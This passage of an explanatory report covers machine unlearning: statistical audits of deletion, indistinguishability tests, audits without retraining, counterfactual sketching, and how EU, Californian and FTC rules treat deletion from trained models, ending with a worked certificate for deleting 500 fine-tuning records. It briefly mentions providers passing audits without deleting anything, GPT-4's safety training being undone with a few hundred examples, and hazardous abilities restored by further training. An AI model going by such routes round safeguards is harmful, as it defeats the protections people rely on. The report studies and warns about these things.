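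Sarmasarkar and colleagues used two datasets, CIFAR-100 and the works of Shakespeare. For CIFAR-100, they used a small image network that reached about 55% accuracy. They chose 4,500 images as candidates for deletion, either at random or from classes that were almost absent from the retain set. For Shakespeare, they used a network of 825,220 weights that predicts the next character. The candidates for deletion were the lines of 33 of 300 speaking roles, cut into 400 pieces.

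The table gives the lower bounds on ε at 95% confidence, assuming δ = 0. The first four methods have no guarantee that applies to these networks. The last is the certified method that cuts the length of the weights and adds noise at every step. Koloskova, one of the three researchers, had helped develop it.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
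| Newton step plus noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then further training | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Alternating ascent and ordinary training | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.2 to 14.4 |
| Certified method with cut weights | 0 | 0 | not tested |

An ε of 80 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10³⁴, so bounds this large refute any claim that the unlearned models resemble retrained ones. The Newton method has a proof of certified removal, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues say the proof requires a convex error, which a neural network doesn't have. More noise lowered the method's bound but made the model much less accurate. Five times the noise reduced the bound from 142.5 to 28.5 and test accuracy from 51% to 42%. Ten times the noise reduced them to 0.2 and 19%.

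The zeros for the certified method are much weaker evidence than the large bounds. For that method the auditor used only six batches of 750 images and 100 runs, and even 100 perfect guesses would have given a bound of about 3.2. The result was also 0 at a target of ε = 100,000, a level that guarantees nothing. For the methods without guarantees, the auditor used 4,500 batches of one image each. In a separate comparison, gradient ascent scored up to 90 with single images but no more than 1.3 with batches of 500. So part of the gap between the two groups comes from the audit's settings. Sarmasarkar and colleagues chose large batches for the certified methods because the noise hides single images too well for the auditor to beat chance.

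They also audited Rewind-to-Delete, a certified method that returns to an earlier checkpoint, and again found small bounds. But its guarantee requires using the whole dataset at every training step, and the noise it needs grows exponentially with the length of training, so the training had to be short. The original model was only about 4% accurate, so it had learned little that could be removed.

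The large bounds also assume δ = 0, so strictly speaking they refute only claims with δ = 0. Practical certificates allow a small δ, and with 4,500 batches even a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ makes the test useless.

For models whose training loss has a single minimum, the bounds came closer to the certified values. For a linear model whose provider adds noise to the trained weights, with a certificate of ε = 10, the audit showed ε was at least 2.5. For a Newton method with one weight and a certificate of ε = 100, it showed ε was at least 2.3. The true values may be lower than the certified ones, or the audit may miss most of the difference.

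The method takes a lot of computing even for small networks. One cycle of training and deletion took 45 minutes to an hour on the GPUs in the experiments, and auditing one setting of the certified method took 1,100 cycles (50 for each of the 20 ways to pick half, plus 100 for the guesses). Nobody could retrain a large language model that many times.

### Telling an unlearned model from a retrained one

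Brimhall and colleagues set a stricter standard, borrowed from the way cryptographers define secure encryption. They describe it as a game between an adversary and a challenger:

1. The adversary chooses a dataset. The challenger trains a model on it and gives the adversary that model, along with the training and unlearning programs.
2. The adversary chooses a forget set.
3. The challenger unlearns the forget set from the model, and separately retrains a model from scratch on the retain set.
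4. The adversary receives both results in random order and guesses which is which.

An unlearning method achieves "computational unlearning" if no efficient adversary can do noticeably better than random guessing at telling the unlearned model from one trained without the forgotten data. The adversary gets the weights of both models in the white-box version, and can only query them in the black-box version.

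They tested four methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Three were heuristic: amnesiac unlearning; selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set; and "bad teacher" unlearning, which trains the model to treat the forget set as an untrained network would. The fourth was the Newton method that scored 142.5 in the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues. They ran 128 trials with random forget sets in each setting.

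The adversary won more than 60% of the time at every forget set size, and its win rate rose as the sets grew. It won every time when the forget set was an entire class of 5,000 images.

One of its two strategies used membership inference. After heuristic unlearning, the forget set usually looked less like training data than it does after retraining, and this overshoot identified the unlearned models. A lower membership score therefore doesn't always mean better unlearning, although researchers have designed some methods to minimize it. The other strategy measured how far each candidate's outputs on the forget set had moved from those of the original model. The outputs of unlearned models had usually moved much less than those of retrained ones.

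For the Newton method, the second strategy won every game at all five noise levels tested, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. But the distance from the original model grew with the noise, and Brimhall and colleagues expect it to match a retrained model's distance at a noise level between 0.001 and 0.01, where this strategy would work less well.

They also prove that a deterministic unlearning method, one that uses no fresh random numbers, can pass only if it is perfect, meaning that it always produces the same model as retraining. There are two cases:

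- If training is random, the adversary runs the unlearning program on the original model itself. The result is identical to one of the two candidates, and that one is the unlearned model. The retrained model would have to match it by coincidence.
- If training is deterministic, the adversary retrains on the retain set itself and recognises the retrained model in the same way. The unlearned model escapes only if it is identical too.

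Ordinary neural networks belong to the first case, so no deterministic unlearning method can pass when applied to them. Brimhall and colleagues list amnesiac unlearning, SSD and the Newton methods among those this rules out.

An honest provider can lose the game even when no trace of the data remains. In the first case of the proof, the adversary recognises a result it has computed, and learns nothing about the deleted record. Providers using some exact methods lose for similar reasons. If a provider trains separate models on 20 shards and retrains one of them, the old and new versions have 19 models in common, whereas a complete retraining would change all 20. The result has exactly the right distribution, but an adversary with the original model wins every time. The game therefore tests for more than exact unlearning requires.

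Noise can hide the difference, but adding it to the answers makes them much less useful. Suppose a provider keeps the original model after every request and relies on differential privacy in its answers. Brimhall and colleagues show that this passes the black-box game only if ε and δ are practically zero, because the adversary may ask the provider to forget the entire dataset. The answers must then look like those of a model trained on nothing, and since the provider hasn't changed the model, its ordinary answers must be equally useless. The proof doesn't apply to differential privacy during training.

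### Audits without a retrained model

A verifier who could retrain the model wouldn't need most of these tests, so several groups have tried to design tests that don't need a retrained model for comparison. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, base their framework on a "proof of ignorance". The framework requires neither a retrained model nor the large sets of extra models that tests such as LiRA use. Any test for ignorance must allow for what a retrained model would still get right.

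Other audits compare the model before and after the deletion. *TAPE* (2025) uses the difference between the two models' outputs. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, define a score for language models that the provider computes itself. For each answer in the data, the provider averages over the tokens

log(probability under the old model) − log(probability under the new model).

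"Auditability" measures how well this average separates the forget set from the retain set, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The experiments on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, covered eleven unlearning methods with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With a tenth of the invented authors in the forget set, gradient ascent scored 0.62, while seven methods scored 1.

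Tiwary and colleagues raise low scores by training the model on the score itself until the average gap on the forget set reaches 6, which means each token is about 400 times less likely on average. This raised gradient ascent's score from 0.62 to 1, but a provider that trains for a test will pass it whether or not the resulting model resembles a retrained one. The score also depends on the statistic used. One method scored 1 with log-probabilities and 0 with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is.

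The wider gap also makes it easier for outsiders to see what the provider deleted. To hide it, the provider lets the old model write the answers and uses the new one as a filter. If the two models differ too much on a draft, the system rejects it and tries again without the words in that draft. Answers about the retained authors improved for most methods, but the provider still uses the model trained on the deleted data. A high score therefore shows that the two models differ on the data requested for deletion, but it can't support a claim that the provider has removed that data's influence from its service.

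Dishonest providers can pass several audits based on outputs without deleting anything, as Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, have shown. Their own audit therefore looks inside the network. The verifier runs the old and new models in a controlled environment that reveals the values in the hidden layers but not the weights. For every record it measures four changes:

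- which units respond most strongly;
- how far the record's internal representation has moved;
- whether the same reference records are still its nearest neighbours;
- how well it still fits among similar records.

The verifier takes the same measurements on an equal number of retained records, because any update to a model changes its hidden layers slightly. It then shuffles the labels "forget" and "retain" many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. It accepts the deletion if at least two of the four measures show a larger difference than that.

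Zhou and colleagues tested the audit on image networks, using three datasets, two exact unlearning methods and four approximate ones. The audit correctly accepted 98.9% of deletions of a whole class and 94.9% of deletions of individual records. It also rejected most updates that only looked like a deletion. When the provider had deleted a different set of records, it rejected 97.6% of claimed class deletions and 93.7% of claimed deletions of individual records.

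"Correctly" here means that the provider ran some unlearning method on the right data. The audit accepted methods such as amnesiac unlearning and SSD, even though Brimhall and colleagues could tell their results apart from retrained models. When the provider had deleted only three quarters of the requested records, the audit still accepted 84% of the class requests and 65% of the others. Acceptance is therefore evidence that the model changed specifically on the requested data, which is a much weaker claim than exact or certified removal. The verifier must also be sure that the provider supplied the genuine old model and is serving the new one to users.

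### Predicting what retraining would have produced

In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) proposes a way to calculate, without retraining, how a model would have behaved if certain records had been left out of its training data. If the method works for large models, it could give auditors the reference behavior they lack.

Each training record is assigned a number w, which is 0 if the provider uses the record fully and 1 if it leaves the record out. The trained model is then a function of these numbers, and so is any measurement on it, such as the probability that it produces a particular sentence. The idea is to work out how the measurement changes near w = 0, where all the data are in use, and extrapolate to w = 1 for the deleted records.

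The earlier average of 1,000 numbers shows how this works. The average was 50, and the person who withdrew had contributed 149.9. If that number counts with weight 1 − w, the average is

(50,000 − 149.9w) / (1,000 − w) = 50 − 0.0999w − 0.0000999w² − …

At w = 1, the first two terms give 49.9001 and the first three give 49.9000001. The correct answer is 49.9.

For a real model, the squared terms alone include one for every pair of records, and a large dataset can contain trillions of records. To avoid storing them all, Gunn has the provider repeat the training many times, each time giving every record a random weight multiplied by a symbol z and replacing each number in the computation with a short polynomial in z. The coefficient of z² then contains a random mixture of all the pair terms, and the coefficients of higher powers contain mixtures of terms for larger groups. To predict the effect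 of a deletion, the provider uses the deleted records' random weights to estimate their share of each mixture. Averaging over many mixtures makes the estimate more accurate.

Earlier methods mostly assume that the effect of deleting several records is the sum of their separate effects. This assumption fails for duplicates, because deleting one of two identical records may change almost nothing, while deleting both removes the information. Gunn's scheme includes these joint effects, and the provider can make its error smaller by using more computing resources.

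Training time, prediction time and storage all grow with the inverse square of the allowed error. For an error of 0.01, training takes roughly 10,000 times as long as ordinary training and requires storage for roughly 10,000 models, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof also assumes what Gunn calls stability, which means that the terms in the expansion shrink quickly as their order rises, so a few of them are enough. In the simplest version of the theorem, the number of deleted records must also stay small and fixed as the dataset grows. A stronger assumption allows more deletions. Gunn found that stability held in "a minimal set of experiments" with microgpt, a tiny language model. Whether it holds for large models is unknown.

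Even an accurate prediction would describe only one retrained model, because the scheme fixes the starting weights, the order of the batches and all other random choices. An auditor would still need to know how much the results of honest retraining vary. The auditor also needs some reason to trust the stored sketches, because the provider makes them. The sketches contain the influence of every record, including the deleted ones, so a provider that keeps them after the audit has not fully deleted the data.

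### What an audit reveals about the data

*Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) considers a provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The provider may falsify its evidence, and a curious auditor may infer private facts about the model and its training data even with limited access. The paper uses information theory to prove that auditing deletion through a model's behaviour reduces privacy.

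With membership inference, for example, a test that can show whether a provider deleted a record can also show that the record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model only on records of patients with a particular disease, the auditor learns the patient's diagnosis. This is harmless if the auditor is the patient, but not if it is someone else with a copy of the record.

Making deletions easier to audit can also make them easier for outsiders to detect. When Tiwary and colleagues widened the gap for gradient ascent, an outside attacker's advantage over guessing rose from 0.10 to 0.30, out of a maximum of 0.5. The filter reduced the advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15, but anyone who obtained the weights could still use the gap to look for the deleted data.

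Audits that compare the old and new models risk revealing the deleted record. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues (2021) and Bertran and colleagues (2024) used the difference between the two models to infer or reconstruct deleted records. An auditor who sees only the new model avoids this leak if the deletion was exact, but needs a retrained model, or a prediction of one, to compare it with.

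## What regulators ask for and what a certificate could say

Neither European nor Californian law requires exact unlearning by name. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to destroy entire models, which makes unlearning unnecessary. Regulators mostly ask for documents, test reports and signed statements as evidence, not proofs about distributions.

### The right to erasure in Europe

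Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, requires organisations to delete personal data "without undue delay", with exceptions that include legal duties and some research. They normally have one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests. The article doesn't mention trained models. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, write that its application to them is still debated, although papers on unlearning often take it for granted. They add that requiring a whole model to be deleted at one person's request would probably be too broad a reading of the article.

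In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, responded to the Irish authority's question of whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model, because training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the weights. A provider may call its model anonymous only if the risk is insignificant, for every person in the training data, that someone will extract their data from the weights or that queries will reveal it, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider every means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

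The anonymity standard concerns what people can extract from a model, whereas exact unlearning concerns what the model would have been without certain records. A model can meet either one and fail the other. A provider that stores only the average of 1,000 people's numbers might meet the anonymity standard even if the average still includes a number that someone has withdrawn. A model retrained without one person's record meets the exact unlearning standard for that person but may still reveal everyone else's data.

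The provider has to supply the evidence, and the national authority checks it. The EDPB lists what the documents should ideally contain: the attacks the provider considered, the measures it took at each stage, the ratio of training data to weights, estimates of how likely re-identification is, and test reports that state who tested the model, when and how. It warns that passing a test for known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". The same limit applies to experimental audits of deletion. If the authority can't confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it can conclude that the provider has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

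If a provider trained on personal data unlawfully, an authority can fine it, restrict the use of the model, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate. In judging proportionality, the authority may consider technical feasibility, cost, and whether retraining would fix the problem. Retraining is therefore a possible remedy, but providers have no general duty to do it. The EDPB mentions unlearning as a voluntary safeguard. A provider could let people report that a model has memorized their data, with steps to reproduce the problem, and then try suitable unlearning techniques.

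In July 2026 the Board adopted draft guidelines on anonymous data, which take account of the EU Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. According to the press release in Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*, data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. A model's weights could then be personal data for a provider that still has the training records but not for a customer that doesn't. Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or infer information about the person. Failing any of these three criteria calls for further analysis. A model open to membership inference would have trouble meeting the third. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026.

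A second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), focuses on keeping personal data out of training sets, for example by excluding certain websites and filtering what a scraper collects. The law may also change. According to Europrivacy, the Board urged the EU in June 2026 not to adopt the Digital Omnibus's proposed changes to the definition of personal data. A narrower definition could exempt more models from the right to erasure.

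Authorities have been enforcing the right to erasure for ordinary records. LaCasse, in *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop*, reports that the European Data Protection Board has published the results of a coordinated enforcement action on this right. The Board's digest of decisions, updated in June 2026, includes cases where people want a company to erase their account or online profile. In Britain, the Information Commission published expectations for developers of generative models on 8 October 2026. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, lists people's rights over their data as one of five topics.

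### California and the Federal Trade Commission

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people require a business to delete personal information it has collected from them. The business has 45 days to respond and can extend this once by another 45. A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, specifies that personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. As in Europe, the law therefore depends on what someone can get out of the model. The amendment doesn't specify how a business should delete information from one. The business sends its answer to the person who made the request, and the state's privacy agency and attorney general can investigate. California's Delete Act goes further for data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. From 2028, an independent auditor must check their compliance every three years.

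The FTC has ordered the deletion of models as well as data. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app. According to the FTC, it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them, and used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The 2021 order required the company to delete those photos, the facial data it had derived without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with its users' biometric data. The company also had to confirm the deletions in written statements sworn under penalty of perjury.

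*Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad in the Columbia Science and Technology Law Review, discusses this order along with *United States v. Kurbo* (2022). In that case, the Department of Justice reached a settlement that required the makers of a weight-loss app for children to destroy models trained on the children's data, report regularly on their compliance and pay $1.5 million. In 2023 the FTC also banned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for five years and ordered it to delete the models it had developed from customers' images.

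Carrying out an FTC deletion order doesn't require comparing distributions. But no computation can confirm that a company has destroyed every copy of a file, so the FTC relies on the company's records and sworn statements, and on the penalties for lying.

Under these orders, a company must destroy a model because of how it was built, even if nobody could extract a photo from it. The EDPB takes nearly the opposite position on a model that a provider trained unlawfully and then made truly anonymous. An authority can still punish the unlawful training, but the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later operation.

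### Is "as if never trained" the right target?

Hutson and colleagues note that data protection authorities have given no definitive guidance on how thorough unlearning must be. This leaves room for a strict standard, which requires a model equivalent to a retrained one, and a tolerant standard, which requires reasonable efforts to keep the data out of the model's outputs.

The case for the strict standard begins with people who object to any use of their data. Even Bogen and colleagues, who are sceptical of unlearning, accept that suppressing outputs may not be a relevant remedy if the problem is lack of consent. Incentives matter too, because a company that trains on data it had no right to use, and then only blocks certain answers, keeps the accuracy it gained. Hutson and colleagues call what remains in the model an "algorithmic shadow", a term they take from the legal scholar Tiffany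 Li.

Filters are also fragile. Hutson and colleagues cite researchers who undid GPT-4's safety training with a few hundred examples, and anyone who has a model's weights can run the model without any filter. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a July 2025 meeting of researchers and regulators at the Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit. One expert there argued that what a model stores matters, regardless of what it routinely outputs.

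The strict standard also helps a verifier, because retraining is a definite procedure. The provider can let an auditor replay it or supply a SNARK showing that it was carried out. By contrast, testing can't confirm that "the model no longer reveals the data," because that claim covers every prompt anyone might try.

Supporters of a tolerant standard can reply that retraining often fails to give people what they want. A model retrained without someone's phone number may still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like from other numbers. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who gives a retrained model public facts about a person, such as their address and age. The model combines these with what it has learned from data about similar people and correctly infers the person's health.

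The strict standard also guarantees only that the records on a list are gone, and deciding what to list takes judgement. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's photographs covers family pictures, or pictures in which the person is standing in the background. Text has the same problem, since people write a single address in many ways.

The other main objection is the amount of computation required. Hutson and colleagues note that training a model with seven billion weights took 184,000 GPU-hours, while an approximate method suppressed its knowledge of Harry Potter in about one. The approximate method has no guarantee, but a provider could hardly retrain the model for each request. It could handle requests together at the next scheduled retraining, but experts at the roundtable doubted that this would work, because developers may prefer to update an existing base model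 instead of training a new one.

Bogen and colleagues conclude that judges and regulators should decide what counts as reasonable best efforts in each context and ask whether the developer took those steps. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar standard for search engines in a 2019 case about Google, allowing measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users in the EU from reaching delisted links. The comparison is imperfect because Google was listing pages that other people had published, while a model's provider chose to train on the data.

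The weakness of a reasonable-efforts standard is that current practice may define what is reasonable. Gray and Smith report that, in the experts' view, developers were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning, and most relied on filters. If regulators accept whatever is customary, they will be accepting filters. The roundtable and the paper by Bogen and colleagues also aren't independent support for tolerance, because Cooper and Liu, two of the four academic researchers thanked in the summary, co-wrote the paper.

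Hutson and colleagues propose a compromise in which providers use exact or certified methods for legally important deletions and filters for everyday protection. A settlement could require a company to remove the data if feasible and delete the model if not, which would give companies a reason to build systems that allow data to be removed. It could also require a report on each deletion for 20 years and cover every model derived from the original.

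Their suggestions for evidence need more care. They want investigators to ask for reproducible hashes of retrained shards, and auditors to compare the weights before and after retraining. Even if the retraining was honest, the hashes will match only if the auditor uses the same hardware and software as the provider. Comparing the weights requires the provider to keep the old ones, which still carry the influence of the deleted data.

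The better standard depends on the complaint. Someone who withdrew consent can reasonably ask for retraining where it is affordable. Someone whose address keeps appearing in a chatbot's answers may be better served by a filter this week than by waiting until next year for a retrained model. In both cases, the certificate has to state what the provider did, because a provider that only added a filter can't claim to have removed the data.

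Certifying that a model has lost a hazardous capability is different from certifying that records were deleted. A deletion certificate covers listed records and a training run that has already happened, but no list of records contains a capability, so a model can lose every listed record and keep the capability. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from school chemistry, and that removing all school chemistry would remove far too much. Users can also supply missing information in the prompt, and researchers have restored hazardous abilities by training a model further on harmless, unrelated material. A capability certificate would therefore have to cover every prompt and every later modification, and the danger also depends on what the user already knows. The usual evidence is much narrower, such as a low score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test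 about biological, chemical and computer-security hazards. A model can score low on that test while still carrying the influence of every record.

### Deleting 500 records from a fine-tuned model

Suppose a company takes an open-weight language model with one billion weights and fine-tunes it in a single pass on 20,000 customer-service chats. Before fine-tuning, it publishes a hash of the dataset. Later, 500 customers, each with one chat in the dataset, close their accounts and ask for deletion.

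Exact deletion is practical for the company because it still has the base model. It discards the fine-tuned weights and repeats the fine-tuning without the deleted chats. Abdullah X's replay of a run this size took about half an hour. With 500 scattered deletions, checkpoints from the fine-tuning run would save almost none of that work. Experts at the roundtable that Gray and Smith describe recommended splitting training this way, by training a base model on safe data and then fine-tuning it on the data that people are more likely to withdraw.

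Before it retrains, the company looks for copies. Suppose it finds that staff had pasted 12 of the chats into other customers' records. If those 12 records stay in the training data, the certificate can be true of the 500 listed records even though the model is still trained on what 12 of the people wrote. The company therefore deletes them too, for a total of 512 records.

An auditor can also test the model from outside. The auditor takes chats from the same period that the company never used for training, and sets a membership inference test so that it wrongly flags 5% of them. If the deletion worked and the test's errors are independent from chat to chat, it should flag about 25 of the 500 deleted chats, and more than 40 only about once in 700 audits. If the company left 100 of the chats in, and the test correctly flags 30% of the chats a model has trained on, it would flag about 50, and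 more than 40 in roughly nine audits out of ten. But if the company left in only five, the test would flag about 26, which is too close to 25 to distinguish from a complete deletion.

The table lists sentences that the certificate might contain. No verifier should be expected to certify the sentence in bold from the weights alone. The sentence with ε and δ is for a company that adjusts its old weights instead of retraining.

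| Sentence | Supporting check | Access required | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new dataset is the old one without these 512 records." | Compare both datasets with their published hashes, or verify a cryptographic proof | Both datasets, or the hashes and the proof | Reworded copies and data the company never declared |
| "Our fine-tuning program, run on the base model and the new dataset, produced the weights with this hash." | Replay the run, or verify a SNARK | The training record, or the hashes and the proof | Rounding on other hardware; whether the company chose a convenient seed or order of batches |
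| "Our procedure gives the same distribution of models as fine-tuning without these records." | Study the program once | Source code | Whether the seed was fresh and random |
| "Our procedure is within ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 of retraining." | Check the theorem, its assumptions and the run | Source code, settings and training record | Rounding; whether any proved method gives a useful model of this size |
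| "A stated membership test flagged no more deleted chats than chance would explain." | Repeat the test | Queries, the deleted chats and comparable unused chats | Better tests; a handful of chats left in |
| "The service did not reproduce a deleted chat under these attacks." | Repeat the attacks | Queries | Other prompts; a filter may hide what the weights contain |
| "Since 1 March, every answer has come from the new weights." | Verify a proof or a signed hardware statement for each answer | The live service | Other services that still run the old weights |
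| "We have destroyed the old weights, their checkpoints and all models derived from them." | Inspect storage and take sworn statements | Premises, records and staff | A hidden copy |
| "The base model never trained on these customers' data." | Search the base model's training data | Another company's records | Incomplete records and unrecognised copies |
| **"These weights carry no influence from the deleted chats."** | **None that uses only the weights** | **No access to the weights is enough** | **Training with the chats and training without them can give the same weights** |

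The first three sentences together support a claim of exact deletion from the fine-tuning stage. The company can reuse the old random seed here because the customers left for reasons unrelated to the model. A regulator that wants evidence about outputs, as the EDPB does, would look mainly at the two sentences about tests. Showing compliance with an order like Everalbum's depends on the sentence about destroying old copies.

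The sentence about the base model is the hardest for this company to support, because another developer trained the model, perhaps on web pages that include posts by the same customers. The EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. The company should consider where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. This assessment is far less thorough than a search of the training data, so the company should limit its certificate to the fine-tuning data.

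Even if every check succeeds, the model may not be anonymous. The other customers' chats are still in the training data, and the company would have to show separately that nobody can extract those chats from the model.
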